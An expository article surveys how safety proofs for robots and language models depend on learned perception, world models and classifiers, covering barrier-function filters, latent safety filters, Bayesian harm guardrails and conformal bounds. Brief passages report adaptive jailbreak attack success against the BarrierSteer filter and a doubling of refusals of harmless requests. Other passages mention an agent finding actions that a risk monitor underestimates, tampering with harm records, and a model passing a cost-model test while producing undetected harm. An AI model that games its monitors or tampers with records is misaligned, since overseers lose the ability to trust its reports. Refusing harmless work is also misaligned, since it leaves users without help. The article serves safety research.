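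Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks as references. A manufacturer then couldn't pass the check by choosing a convenient definition of a stop sign. This would restore the independence that a sound check requires, but the reference could still be wrong, and every product certified against it could share its errors.

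### When the network is slightly wrong

A margin can make up for an error of limited size. Suppose that the robot's network estimates the distance to the person instead of raising a flag. The true distance is *d*, the estimate is d̂, and the network never overestimates by more than *e*, so *d* is at least d̂ − e. The barrier function for the braking robot was h = d − v²/(2a). The filter can't compute *h*, but it can compute a cautious version:

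ĥ = d̂ − e − v²/(2a)

After subtracting *e*, the estimate ĥ is never larger than *h*. The rate at which *h* changes, −v − (v/a)u, depends on the speed and the action but not on the distance, so if the robot measures its speed correctly, the error affects only the other side of the barrier condition, −α(h). Since α is increasing, any action that satisfies the condition with ĥ also satisfies it with *h*. If ĥ falls below zero, the filter brakes fully, which keeps *h* constant. Subtracting *e* therefore restores the guarantee that *h* never becomes negative.

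If *e* is half a metre and the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the filter without the correction can begin full braking half a metre too late. The robot then reaches the person at up to 1.4 m/s, as it did in the earlier example where the network overestimated the braking. With the correction, the robot stops before reaching the person, but it stops half a metre too early whenever the network is exactly right.

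Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, proved the general result. In their version, the filter subtracts the following quantity from the left-hand side of the barrier condition:

ε(y) · (L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖)

Here *y* is the measurement, such as a camera image, and ε(y) is the largest error the network can make on it. The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ are upper bounds on how fast the terms of the condition change with the state. The last term grows with the size of the action, so a larger action needs a larger margin. For an error in the robot's distance, with α(h) = h, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is one, so the margin is again *e*.

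The theorem has two demanding premises. The first is that the error stays within its bound for every measurement that can arise in the safe set. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research usually studies average error instead. A network can have an average error of 5 centimetres and still be wrong by 20 metres on one image in 400. The second is that the measurement fully determines the state. This fails when a person stands behind a rack, because the image is the same whether or not anyone is there, so no network could detect the person from it.

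The method was tested on a simulated Segway that learned to estimate its position and tilt from 800 labelled images. An ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the new one kept it inside. The new filter's guarantee assumed that the learned estimates would be off by at most 0.2, but the largest error during its run was 0.201, even in a simulation that its designers controlled. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore didn't cover the run, even though the Segway stayed safe.

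### When the network misses the person

Now suppose the person is 2 metres away and the network doesn't detect them. It might output the distance to the wall behind them, 20 metres, an error of 18 metres. A robot with an 18-metre margin would have to stop 18 metres from every wall. In an open hall, the network might detect nothing ahead, and then no finite margin is large enough. To cover every possible miss, the filter would have to treat each empty view as if a person were touching the bumper, so the robot could never move.

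Missed detections therefore require a different kind of assumption than small distance errors do. The proof could assume the limit on consecutive missed frames mentioned earlier, or that a second sensor detects anyone the camera misses. Either assumption could work, because the robot could drive slowly enough to allow for the delay in detection.

### Latent safety filters

So far the network has answered one question about the present. A latent safety filter uses learned components for almost everything, so that a robot can avoid hazards like spills that nobody can express as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one in five steps:

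1. An encoder network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers *z*, called the latent state.
2. A second network predicts the next latent state, z′, from *z* and the robot's action *a*. The encoder and this predictor together form the world model, and both learn from recordings of the robot.
3. People label recorded images as failures or not. A classifier learns a score ℓ(z) that is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
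4. A learning algorithm approximates a value V(z), which satisfies V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}, where the maximum is over all available actions.
5. During operation, the filter predicts where the proposed action leads. If the value there is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the robot switches to a backup controller that tries to keep the value as high as possible.

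The fourth step, reachability analysis, computes V(z), the lowest score the robot will ever reach if it acts as well as it can from now on. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In one simulation, a robot arm knocked over two blocks. The classifier detected a failure only at the 28th time step, when the blocks were lying flat, but V was already negative at the 14th, when they began to tip.

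Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car for which they could compute the exact answer. From 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable, the filter avoided it in 240. A similar filter with access to the car's true position managed 246. They then tried two tasks without an exact answer:

| Task | Runs | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
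| Simulated arm lifts a block from between two others without toppling them | 50 | 18 | 10 |
| Real arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, with a badly trained controller | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Real arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, with a well-trained controller | 15 | 1 | 1 |

The paper reports that the badly trained controller's spill rate fell from 73.4% to 26.4%. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single Skittle, and the fourth about a quarter of the bag. This is a large improvement, but four spills in only 15 runs are consistent with a true spill rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

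The same filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth, but it failed with stiffer bags of M&Ms. Nakamura's team suggests that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the predictor had never learned how a stiff bag moves. If so, the filter needed both a correct label for "spill" and a correct prediction of which actions would cause one.

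Nobody has proved either reading of the theorem for this system. Nakamura and colleagues write that an exact solution would assure only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Their solution is approximate because the latent state is too large for an exact one, and they state that the implementation lacks formal assurances. Errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine, and nobody has a bound on the total. The labels also cover only failures visible to the cameras, so a sweet that rolls out of view isn't labelled as a spill.

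Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that when a robot enters a situation its training data didn't cover, the world model can predict a jump from the failure region to a safe state. A filter that relies on this prediction would allow the action. A filter that also estimates the model's uncertainty can avoid unfamiliar situations, but a threshold on that estimate then becomes part of the definition of "unsafe". *AnySafe* (2025) lets the definition change while the robot is operating. Its failure set contains every latent state whose similarity to a specified one exceeds a calibrated threshold. Calibration can show how well the threshold worked on test examples, but similarity between latent states still doesn't define what a spill is.

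### Constraints proposed by language models

Nakamura and colleagues labelled their images by hand, but they suggest that a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, could do it instead. This would save a great deal of work, but it would add a step to the argument because the classifier would be trained to reproduce the model's labels for spills. If the model also selected which hazards to look for, the specification would lack any hazard it omitted, and the proof would still succeed.

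When a model writes the constraint as a formula over measured quantities, people can check it more easily. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote barrier functions to keep a car in its lane. Let *y* be the car's distance from the centre of the lane and *w* the largest distance allowed. One of the published examples is

1 − (|y|/w)³

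which is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it, as it should be. Another, as printed, is

exp(−|y|/w) − 1

which is zero at the exact centre and negative everywhere else. Taken literally, it makes every other position in the lane unsafe. This may be a misprint, since the paper reports that the car followed the same path with different generated functions. In either case, a reader can find the fault by substituting a few numbers, because *y* and *w* have agreed meanings. A reader can't do the same with a classifier over images.

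*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, compares using language to set up a controller with model predictive control, a classical method that repeatedly plans ahead within stated limits. It concludes that the language-driven approach gives up the formal guarantees of the classical method.

### Barrier functions for text

Several groups have applied the same mathematics to the output of language models, with a text classifier in place of the unsafe set. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) placed a safety filter between Llama 3 and its output, using a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to evaluate the text. The filter intervenes when the next token (a word or part of a word) would take the text out of the set that RoBERTa scores as acceptable. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) describe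 the purpose as ensuring "user-desirable text generation". They present it as an advantage that designers can use an existing text-evaluation model directly in the filter. The filter then repeats any errors that model makes.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* contains a stronger theorem. It treats the tokens as the state of a system that changes continuously, and proves that controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets some mild assumptions a control barrier function. These assumptions concern the function's mathematical form, not what it measures, so the theorem would hold equally for a good toxicity classifier, a bad one, or a score for how cheerful the text is. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the approach can produce language models "capable of ensuring safety of its outputs".

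Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* and are much more explicit about its scope. They aim to keep the text below the toxicity threshold by a margin. Their barrier function is h = γ − s, where *s* is the classifier's toxicity score and γ is the threshold. They prove that *h* never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is lower. The result requires a suitable starting point, unlimited control over the first token, and a region in which the classifier's score always responds to changes in the last token.

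Their filter also needs a smooth classifier. Many real classifiers are not smooth, so Singh and colleagues allow the filter to use a smooth substitute. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than η, a margin of ε on the substitute leaves a margin of at least ε − η on the original. The same subtraction protected the braking robot, but here it accounts only for the difference between the two classifiers, not for the difference between a classifier and actual toxicity.

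The simulation involves no text, although the paper's title refers to text generation. It has two tokens, each a point on a circle, and "toxicity" depends on the angle between the second point and a fixed safe direction. In 150 trials, no run crossed the toxicity threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin that the theorem protects. Singh and colleagues consider it a plausible cause of these breaches that the theorem assumes continuous control, while a computer acts in steps. They write that their guarantees are about the mathematical model and the score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

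*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on working language models. It trains classifiers on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token. If a hidden state falls on the unsafe side of a classifier, a filter moves it towards the safe side before the model continues. The training labels are coarse because every token in a harmful response counts as unsafe, including an innocuous opening.

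Tran and colleagues' theorem is that the correction satisfies the barrier condition for the learned classifiers, under a local approximation that covers one step at a time. They state that this result depends on the classifiers capturing the intended property, and that it gives no worst-case guarantee for the generated text. Another abstract of *BarrierSteer*, on the ICLR website, omits this condition from its opening and calls for mechanisms with "rigorous theoretical guarantees".

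The experiments indicate how much the condition matters. The table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful text. The static attacks are of nine kinds that were also used to train the classifiers, but the harmful requests were new. The adaptive attack adjusts to the defended model, and the classifiers were not trained on it.

| Language model | Static attacks, without and with the filter | Adaptive attack, without and with the filter |
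|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5%, 0% | 70%, 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 24.8% |

The filter applies the same inequality in both columns, so the theorem can't explain the difference between them. The remaining failures must come from hidden states that the classifiers label wrongly, or from steps where the local approximation doesn't hold. On Qwen2-1.5B, making the corrections ten times stronger halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 12.7%. But like the robot with an enormous margin, the model became safer mainly by doing less, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 29% to 60%.

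Even these percentages depend on a network, because an automated classifier determined which responses were harmful. Tran and colleagues cite the same classifier as a possible source of training labels. If it supplied them, any type of harm it fails to detect could be missing from the labels, the barrier and the reported failure rate. People could check its classifications by reading the responses, but they would first have to agree on what counts as harmful.

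Deciding what counts as unsafe is easier when the harm is a physical event, because observers can usually agree on whether, say, a car has crashed. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that AI systems which act for their users, from shopping assistants to cars, should prevent the harm their actions would lead to instead of only blocking harmful content. But to prevent a crash, a filter has to predict what an action will lead to, so its guarantee also depends on a model of the world.

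## What does a proof about a learned world model say about the world?

A robot's designers can write equations for its brakes, but nobody has equations for how a bag of sweets deforms or what a camera will see on a wet runway. A network can learn to predict such things from recordings. The verifier then works with the network's predictions, and a small error in them can matter a great deal if the system runs long enough.

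### How errors add up

For a given state and action, the real system has some probability distribution over next states, and the model predicts another. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a collision at the next step has a real probability of 0.0003 and a predicted probability of 0.0002, the distance is at least 0.0001.

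Assume that this distance is at most ε for every state and action. Then, for any controller,

|P(failure within H steps) − P̂(failure within H steps)| ≤ Hε

where P refers to the real system and P̂ to the model.

To see why, we can run the two side by side from the same starting state. A standard result in probability theory lets us draw the two next states together, so that each follows its own distribution and they differ with probability at most ε. As long as the runs agree, each step separates them with probability at most ε, so the chance that they separate within H steps is at most Hε. If they never separate, either both fail or neither does, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most the chance of separation.

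Suppose ε is 0.0001 and H is 1,000, which is 50 seconds for a robot that makes 20 decisions a second. The allowance Hε is then 0.1. If a verifier proves that the robot fails in the model with probability one in a million, we know only that the real robot fails with probability at most 0.100001. To reduce the allowance to one in a million, ε would have to be one in a billion.

Actual failure rates can come close to the bound. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone walks out from behind a rack, too close for the robot to stop, and that the model omits this but is otherwise perfect. Then ε is 0.0001, the model predicts no failures, and the real robot has a 9.5% chance of hitting someone within 1,000 steps. If the model were wrong only about harmless events, the gap between predicted and actual failure rates would be much smaller, but ε alone doesn't distinguish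 harmless errors from dangerous ones.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses an inequality of the same form to compare an agent's chance of reaching a goal in a model with its chance in the real environment. The size of the one-step error is again a premise of the proof.

### Why the bound has to hold at every state

Developers usually report a model's average error on test data, which can hide a very large error, as with the distance estimates discussed earlier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor, then finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the training data contained none of the forklifts that use it.

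As a made-up example, suppose the shortcut accounts for 1 in 10,000 test steps, and the model is completely wrong there and perfect everywhere else. Its average error is then 0.0001, but its error in the shortcut is 1. A new controller that takes the shortcut on every trip could crash on every trip. A controller that plans with the model is likely to take the shortcut, because the model's mistake makes it look attractive.

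Some safety proofs assume a bound on a learned model's error that holds everywhere. For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that a learned estimate of the agent's objective is off by no more than a fixed amount at every possible history. A finite number of tests can't establish this without a further assumption about the untested histories.

One such assumption limits how quickly the error can change. If the error grows by at most *L* for each metre, and no state is more than 5 centimetres from a tested one, then the error nowhere exceeds the largest measured value by more than 0.05*L*. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses a limit of this kind, called a Lipschitz constant, to extend sampled errors to the whole state space with a stated confidence. The guarantee then depends on the constant, and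 for a robot near a kerb there may be no small constant, since a centimetre can decide whether it rolls on or stops. The paper also points out that simulators can supply many samples in parallel. But these samples can only show how far the mathematical model is from the simulator, and someone still has to compare the simulator with the real machine.

Total variation is also a poor measure for many physical predictions. If the model puts the robot at exactly 2 metres and it is really at 2.001, the distance is 1, the largest possible, although the error is a millimetre. The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the error by measuring the average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. *SPiDR* (2025) proves a high-probability bound on this distance between simulated and real dynamics. The leading term is the disagreement among many versions of a simulator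 about what happens next, which developers can compute before the robot runs. But the bound requires reality to resemble the range of simulators. If they all have dry floors, they can agree perfectly and still mispredict what happens on a wet one.

### Replacing the camera with a network

Verifying a camera-based controller requires a description of the images it might receive in each state. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate the possible images. Their controller steers a small aircraft along a runway using wing-camera images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. The state is just the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading.

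Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator received the state and two extra numbers that accounted for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a centre-line dash was visible. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input, which gave a combined network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing verifiers to handle. After dividing the states into 16,384 cells, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states and reaches the area near the centre line within 16 seconds.

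The proof holds for every image the generator can produce. Extending it to the real aircraft relies on the bridging assumption that the camera's images never cause a steering command outside the range the verifier computed from the generated images. Katz and colleagues tested the generator by finding the closest image it could produce to each of the 10,000 training images. The worst match for their chosen generator had a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge. But the training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day for later work.

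A generator that produces too little variety can make the proof easier. One generator that Katz and colleagues tried seemed to produce only views from between the dashes. They rejected it, but a verifier would have accepted it, and the resulting theorem would not have covered an aircraft whose camera sees a dash. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after early verification results revealed strange images at its edges. This was probably reasonable, since their test showed little loss of quality, but it changed which images the theorem covers, and the verifier can't check whether such a change is justified.

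#### Better images, harder proofs

Later work applied the method to a car that must stop before an obstacle. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved all of these states using the same greyscale GAN. They also trained a new image model for the colour version of the task, with extra inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range.

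| Image model | Structural similarity to unseen frames (1 is identical) | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Cells undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Many of the failures are unavoidable, since a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop even under full braking, and some runs start much closer. Nearly all the undecided cells are ones the verifier hasn't analysed yet.

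The complete proof concerns the less faithful images. Akinwande and colleagues report that the GANs reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose its structure. A similar trade-off affected the network that estimates distance from the image. The original design for the colour task had an average error of 0.17 metres, but in about 10 GPU-hours the verifier could prove only 10 cells safe with it. The verifier proved 120 cells safe with a simpler network, so the colour results use that network, whose error is 0.38 metres.

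The physical inputs are an improvement because they make the assumption readable. An engineer can compare a stated range of lighting with conditions on the road, so the assumption is falsifiable, as Li and colleagues require. But the range covers only the conditions someone chose to include, and mud on the lens may not be among them. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models on simulated frames and state that no formal guarantee relates the image model to the camera it replaces.

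*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the extra inputs, so that its model produces exactly one image for each state. This made the proofs much tighter. For a cart balancing a pole, the range of safety margins that the verifier couldn't rule out shrank from 0.963 to 0.014. But this approach treats the image as depending only on the state, so the model can't represent the same obstacle at the same distance in both sunshine and rain.

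Geng and colleagues also found that accurate pixels aren't enough. In a task where a car must climb a hill, a model trained only to reproduce images led the car along paths that differed from the true ones by 3.05% of the state range. When they also trained the model to make the controller act as it would on the true image, the difference fell to 0.07%, although the pixel error rose slightly. A small blur can matter if it covers the feature the controller uses. But this training fits the model to one controller, so a new controller may need a new model. Geng and colleagues write that their certificates hold only for the system with the substitute camera, and they leave the transfer to the real system for future work.

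Another option is to keep the camera out of the safety argument. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot with a verified shield that relies on dedicated safety sensors, so drift in the robot's other inputs doesn't invalidate the proof. With the shield active, the robot had no collisions in 18 indoor runs, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. However, zero collisions in 18 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of nearly 19%. The guarantee depends on correct calibration of the safety sensors, which is much easier to check than a network's learned representation of a runway. It covers only hazards those sensors can detect.

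### Measuring the error where the controller goes

If the controller is fixed, its designers don't need an error bound at every state. In the side-by-side argument, the runs can separate only in a state the real system visits. The chance of separation within H steps is therefore at most the sum of the average errors at each step, where each average is over the states the real system visits under this controller.

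Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez developed guarantees of this kind in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021). They start with a controller that has learned its task by trial and error in an environment whose equations are unknown. From recordings of the controller's behaviour, an autoencoder learns to sort the continuous states into a finite set of latent states and to estimate the probabilities of moving between them. These states and probabilities form a small model, and standard verification tools can then compute the probability that it reaches a failure state.

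Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average difference between the latent model's predictions and the real transitions limits how differently the latent model and the real environment behave, and they give a way to estimate this average from samples. Earlier bounds of this type needed the worst error over the whole state space, which Delgrange and colleagues describe as often infeasible to measure. Their results discount future events by a factor of γ per step, which replaces H in the arithmetic with about 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, an average error of 0.0001 again gives an allowance of about 0.1.

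The guarantee requires the system to keep returning to the same range of states, as it does if it restarts after every episode. It also requires real states that share a latent state to have the same labels, such as "collision". The construction can ensure that the labels match, but not that they are correct. If a network supplies them, the proof is again about what the network labels a collision.

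The most restrictive condition is that the controller must not change. The average describes the states that this controller visits, so a controller that discovers the shortcut needs a new average. Delgrange criticises current estimates of model error on the same grounds in the later paper. They often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored state space, and neither assumption holds when the agent keeps learning. The proposed remedy is to update the estimates during operation and have the verifier mark unfamiliar routes as uncertified. This is a research agenda, and its success would depend on recognising an unfamiliar route before the robot takes it.

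### Approximating equations that are already known

A proof can bound a world model's error if the model approximates known equations. For the taxiing aircraft, the sideways speed is 5 sin θ metres per second, where θ is the heading in radians. A verifier handles straight lines more easily than sines, so the model can use 5θ instead. By calculus, θ and sin θ differ by at most |θ|³/6. For every heading within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the error in the sideways speed is less than a millimetre per second.

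Vertovec and colleagues prove their limits this way. The approximation could also be a neural network. A verifier can bound the difference between the network and the equations over a whole region, because both are formulas it can evaluate.

The proof then needs a margin for the error. Suppose the approximation f̂ is never farther than δ from the true dynamics *f*. For a system without a control input, the barrier condition holds for *f* if

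∇h(x)·f̂(x) − ‖∇h(x)‖δ ≥ −α(h(x))

since the error can change the rate of *h* by at most ‖∇h(x)‖δ. Unlike Hε, this allowance doesn't grow with time. The margin covers the worst error at every instant, so the system stays in the safe set however long it runs. A small probability of an arbitrarily large error has no such margin, and its contribution grows with every step.

The proof still assumes that the equations describe the machine, but engineers have long tested formulas such as the one for braking. The method does not help with bags of sweets or pedestrians, because no one has trustworthy equations for them that the network could approximate.

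### Using many models at once

A system can assign probabilities to many learned models instead of relying on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to decide whether to allow an AI agent's proposed action. They call each model a theory. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the observations.

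Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and predict that an action causes harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.9. The weighted average is about 0.012. If the third theory is true, this average understates the risk by a factor of more than 70. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

Their simplest result selects the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. In the example, this is the third theory, so the estimated risk is 0.9. The selected theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, so once the true theory has the highest posterior probability, the selected theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one. This eventually happens if the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. But the result gives no general figure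 for how many observations this takes, so an operator wouldn't know when the bound had started to apply.

A second result allows the data to change over time and holds from the start. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk is the highest that any remaining theory predicts. In the example, α = 0.05 removes the third theory and gives a risk of 0.02, while α = 0.005 keeps it and gives 0.9.

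Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this estimate. The bound holds because the true theory tends to predict the data well. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays on the list. The guarantee requires caution, because a small α lets very unlikely theories block an action. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.01, α must be below one in a hundred million.

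They tested this on a simulated game with ten levers, in which a lever explodes if its reward is too high. With a small α, the agent rarely died but earned little, because the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the method did about as well as the simple weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

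#### When the true theory is missing

In the lever game, the truth was always one of 1,024 theories with equal prior probability. The bounds require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. If it isn't, the posterior in the independent case settles on the listed theories that best predict the observations. Such a theory may predict ordinary days in the warehouse very well and still be wrong about the one event that injures someone.

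Even the most pessimistic theory on the list will underestimate the risk if none of the theories allows for people stepping out from behind racks, and more data from quiet days will only increase confidence in the less pessimistic ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) avoids choosing a prior by deriving bounds over all causal models compatible with an agent's observed behaviour. This removes the risk of giving the truth too little weight, but the bounds must allow for every compatible model, however implausible, and they still hold only if the true model is in the class considered.

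It may be impossible to identify even the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If a recording fails, the theory about records will fit the data better. In the Skittles experiment, a recording could fail when a sweet rolls out of the camera's view. A small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list until the first failure, so a system could still avoid tampering with the records if the theory of real harm counts tampering as harmful.

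A practical system would also need a neural network to estimate the posterior, because calculating it exactly would take far too much computation. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Under assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one that causes harm by systematically understating risks. The theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior, not by what happens in the world. They acknowledge this and note that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient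 or the prior is bad. They exclude harm from such honest mistakes. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor may report a low risk, and the guardrail will let the action through.

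## Can measured error rates fill the gap that the proof leaves?

A safety proof for a system with a learned part usually depends on an error bound that no verifier can supply. For example, the braking robot's filter is safe if its network never overestimates the distance to a person by more than *e*, and someone has to find *e* by measurement. Statistical methods can provide a guarantee for such a measurement without knowledge of how the network works. However, that guarantee only covers how often the bound holds, and the proof requires it to hold every time.

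### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a sample of measured errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers drive the robot on 999 separate runs with a laser scanner that records the true distance. For each run they note a score *s*, the largest overestimate the network made. They choose a tolerated failure rate α, say 1%, and sort the scores. The bound *q* is the score in position

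k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where *n* is the number of runs and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here *k* is 990, so *q* is the 990th smallest score. If that is half a metre, the engineers set *e* to half a metre. The coverage statement is

P(new score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

so on a new run the network's overestimates stay within half a metre with probability at least 99%.

The proof is short. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It exceeds *q* only if it takes one of the last ten, and the probability of that is 10 in 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) emphasises that this works for any model and any distribution of errors. A bad network produces a large *q*, which makes the robot stop a long way from everyone. *Formal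 Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) recommends the method for autonomous systems partly because it scales to complex ones.

The condition that "nothing distinguishes the new run" is called exchangeability, which means that the scores would be just as probable in any other order. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it, but successive video frames don't, because each closely resembles the last. This is one reason to score whole runs. Another is that a 1% failure rate per image would allow an average of ten failures in a 50-second run with 20 decisions a second. Exchangeability fails if conditions change, which is why Li and colleagues use the absence of distribution shift as their example of an assumption.

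The 99% is also an average over calibration samples and over situations. An unlucky calibration sample gives a *q* that is too small. With 1,000 calibration points and a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates say the true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. The averaging over situations is more dangerous. They describe a hypothetical method that always succeeds for 90% of people and always fails for the other 10%, which gives it exactly 90% coverage. Likewise, if 1% of the robot's runs involve someone crouching, and the network fails on all of those, the robot can have 99% coverage and still give crouching people no protection.

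Engineers can calibrate separately for any group they can name. For the robot's flag, the bridging assumption was that the flag goes up whenever a person is near, so they should calibrate on images that contain a person. They can set the flag's threshold low enough to catch at least 99% of those images. If they used all images, thousands of correct answers about empty floor would hide the misses. They can do the same for crouching people, provided someone has thought of crouching and collected enough examples.

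Measured error rates can't fill the gap for every situation. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), a method that guaranteed coverage for each input separately, without assumptions about the distribution, would have to produce intervals of infinite expected length whenever the data are continuous. Roughly, this is because the same situation never occurs twice, so the calibration data contain no earlier error for it.

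### How many trials a rare failure needs

A tolerated failure rate α of 1% is far too high for a robot that works among people. But if α is one in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration runs. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and the only valid bound is infinity.

Counting failures directly requires a similar number of trials. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial.

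| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | Time for one robot, at 50 seconds a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 17 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.8 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 4.7 million trials. A hundred robots could share the work, but the engineers would have to repeat the trials after retraining the network. Some proofs need even lower rates. The previous section's bound on world-model error was useful over 1,000 steps only if the error was one in a billion per step. Showing that even one kind of unmodelled event is rarer than that would take three billion steps in which it never occurs.

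The trials also have to be independent. Three million runs past the same ten employees provide very little evidence about whether the network recognises an eleventh. A count of zero rules out only the failures that someone would have noticed, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm.

### When a network also supplies the labels

People can see whether a robot has hit someone, but they have to read a chatbot's replies to check them for harm. This is expensive, so developers often have another network score the replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) developed a training method with a statistical guarantee about such scores. People first compare pairs of replies and mark the more harmful one. A network called the cost model then learns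 from these comparisons to give more harmful replies a higher number, *C*.

The method then trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost low, and tests it on prompts that it held back from training. From the costs of the replies, it computes an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound is no higher than a threshold τ, the method returns the trained model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any model it returns satisfies

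E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's reply and E is the average over both.

The theorem is about the cost model's output, so if the cost model gives low scores to some type of harm, the language model can pass the test while producing it. The language model can also pass despite a severe failure that the cost model detects, because the test uses the average cost. Ninety-nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 average −0.49, which passes if τ is zero.

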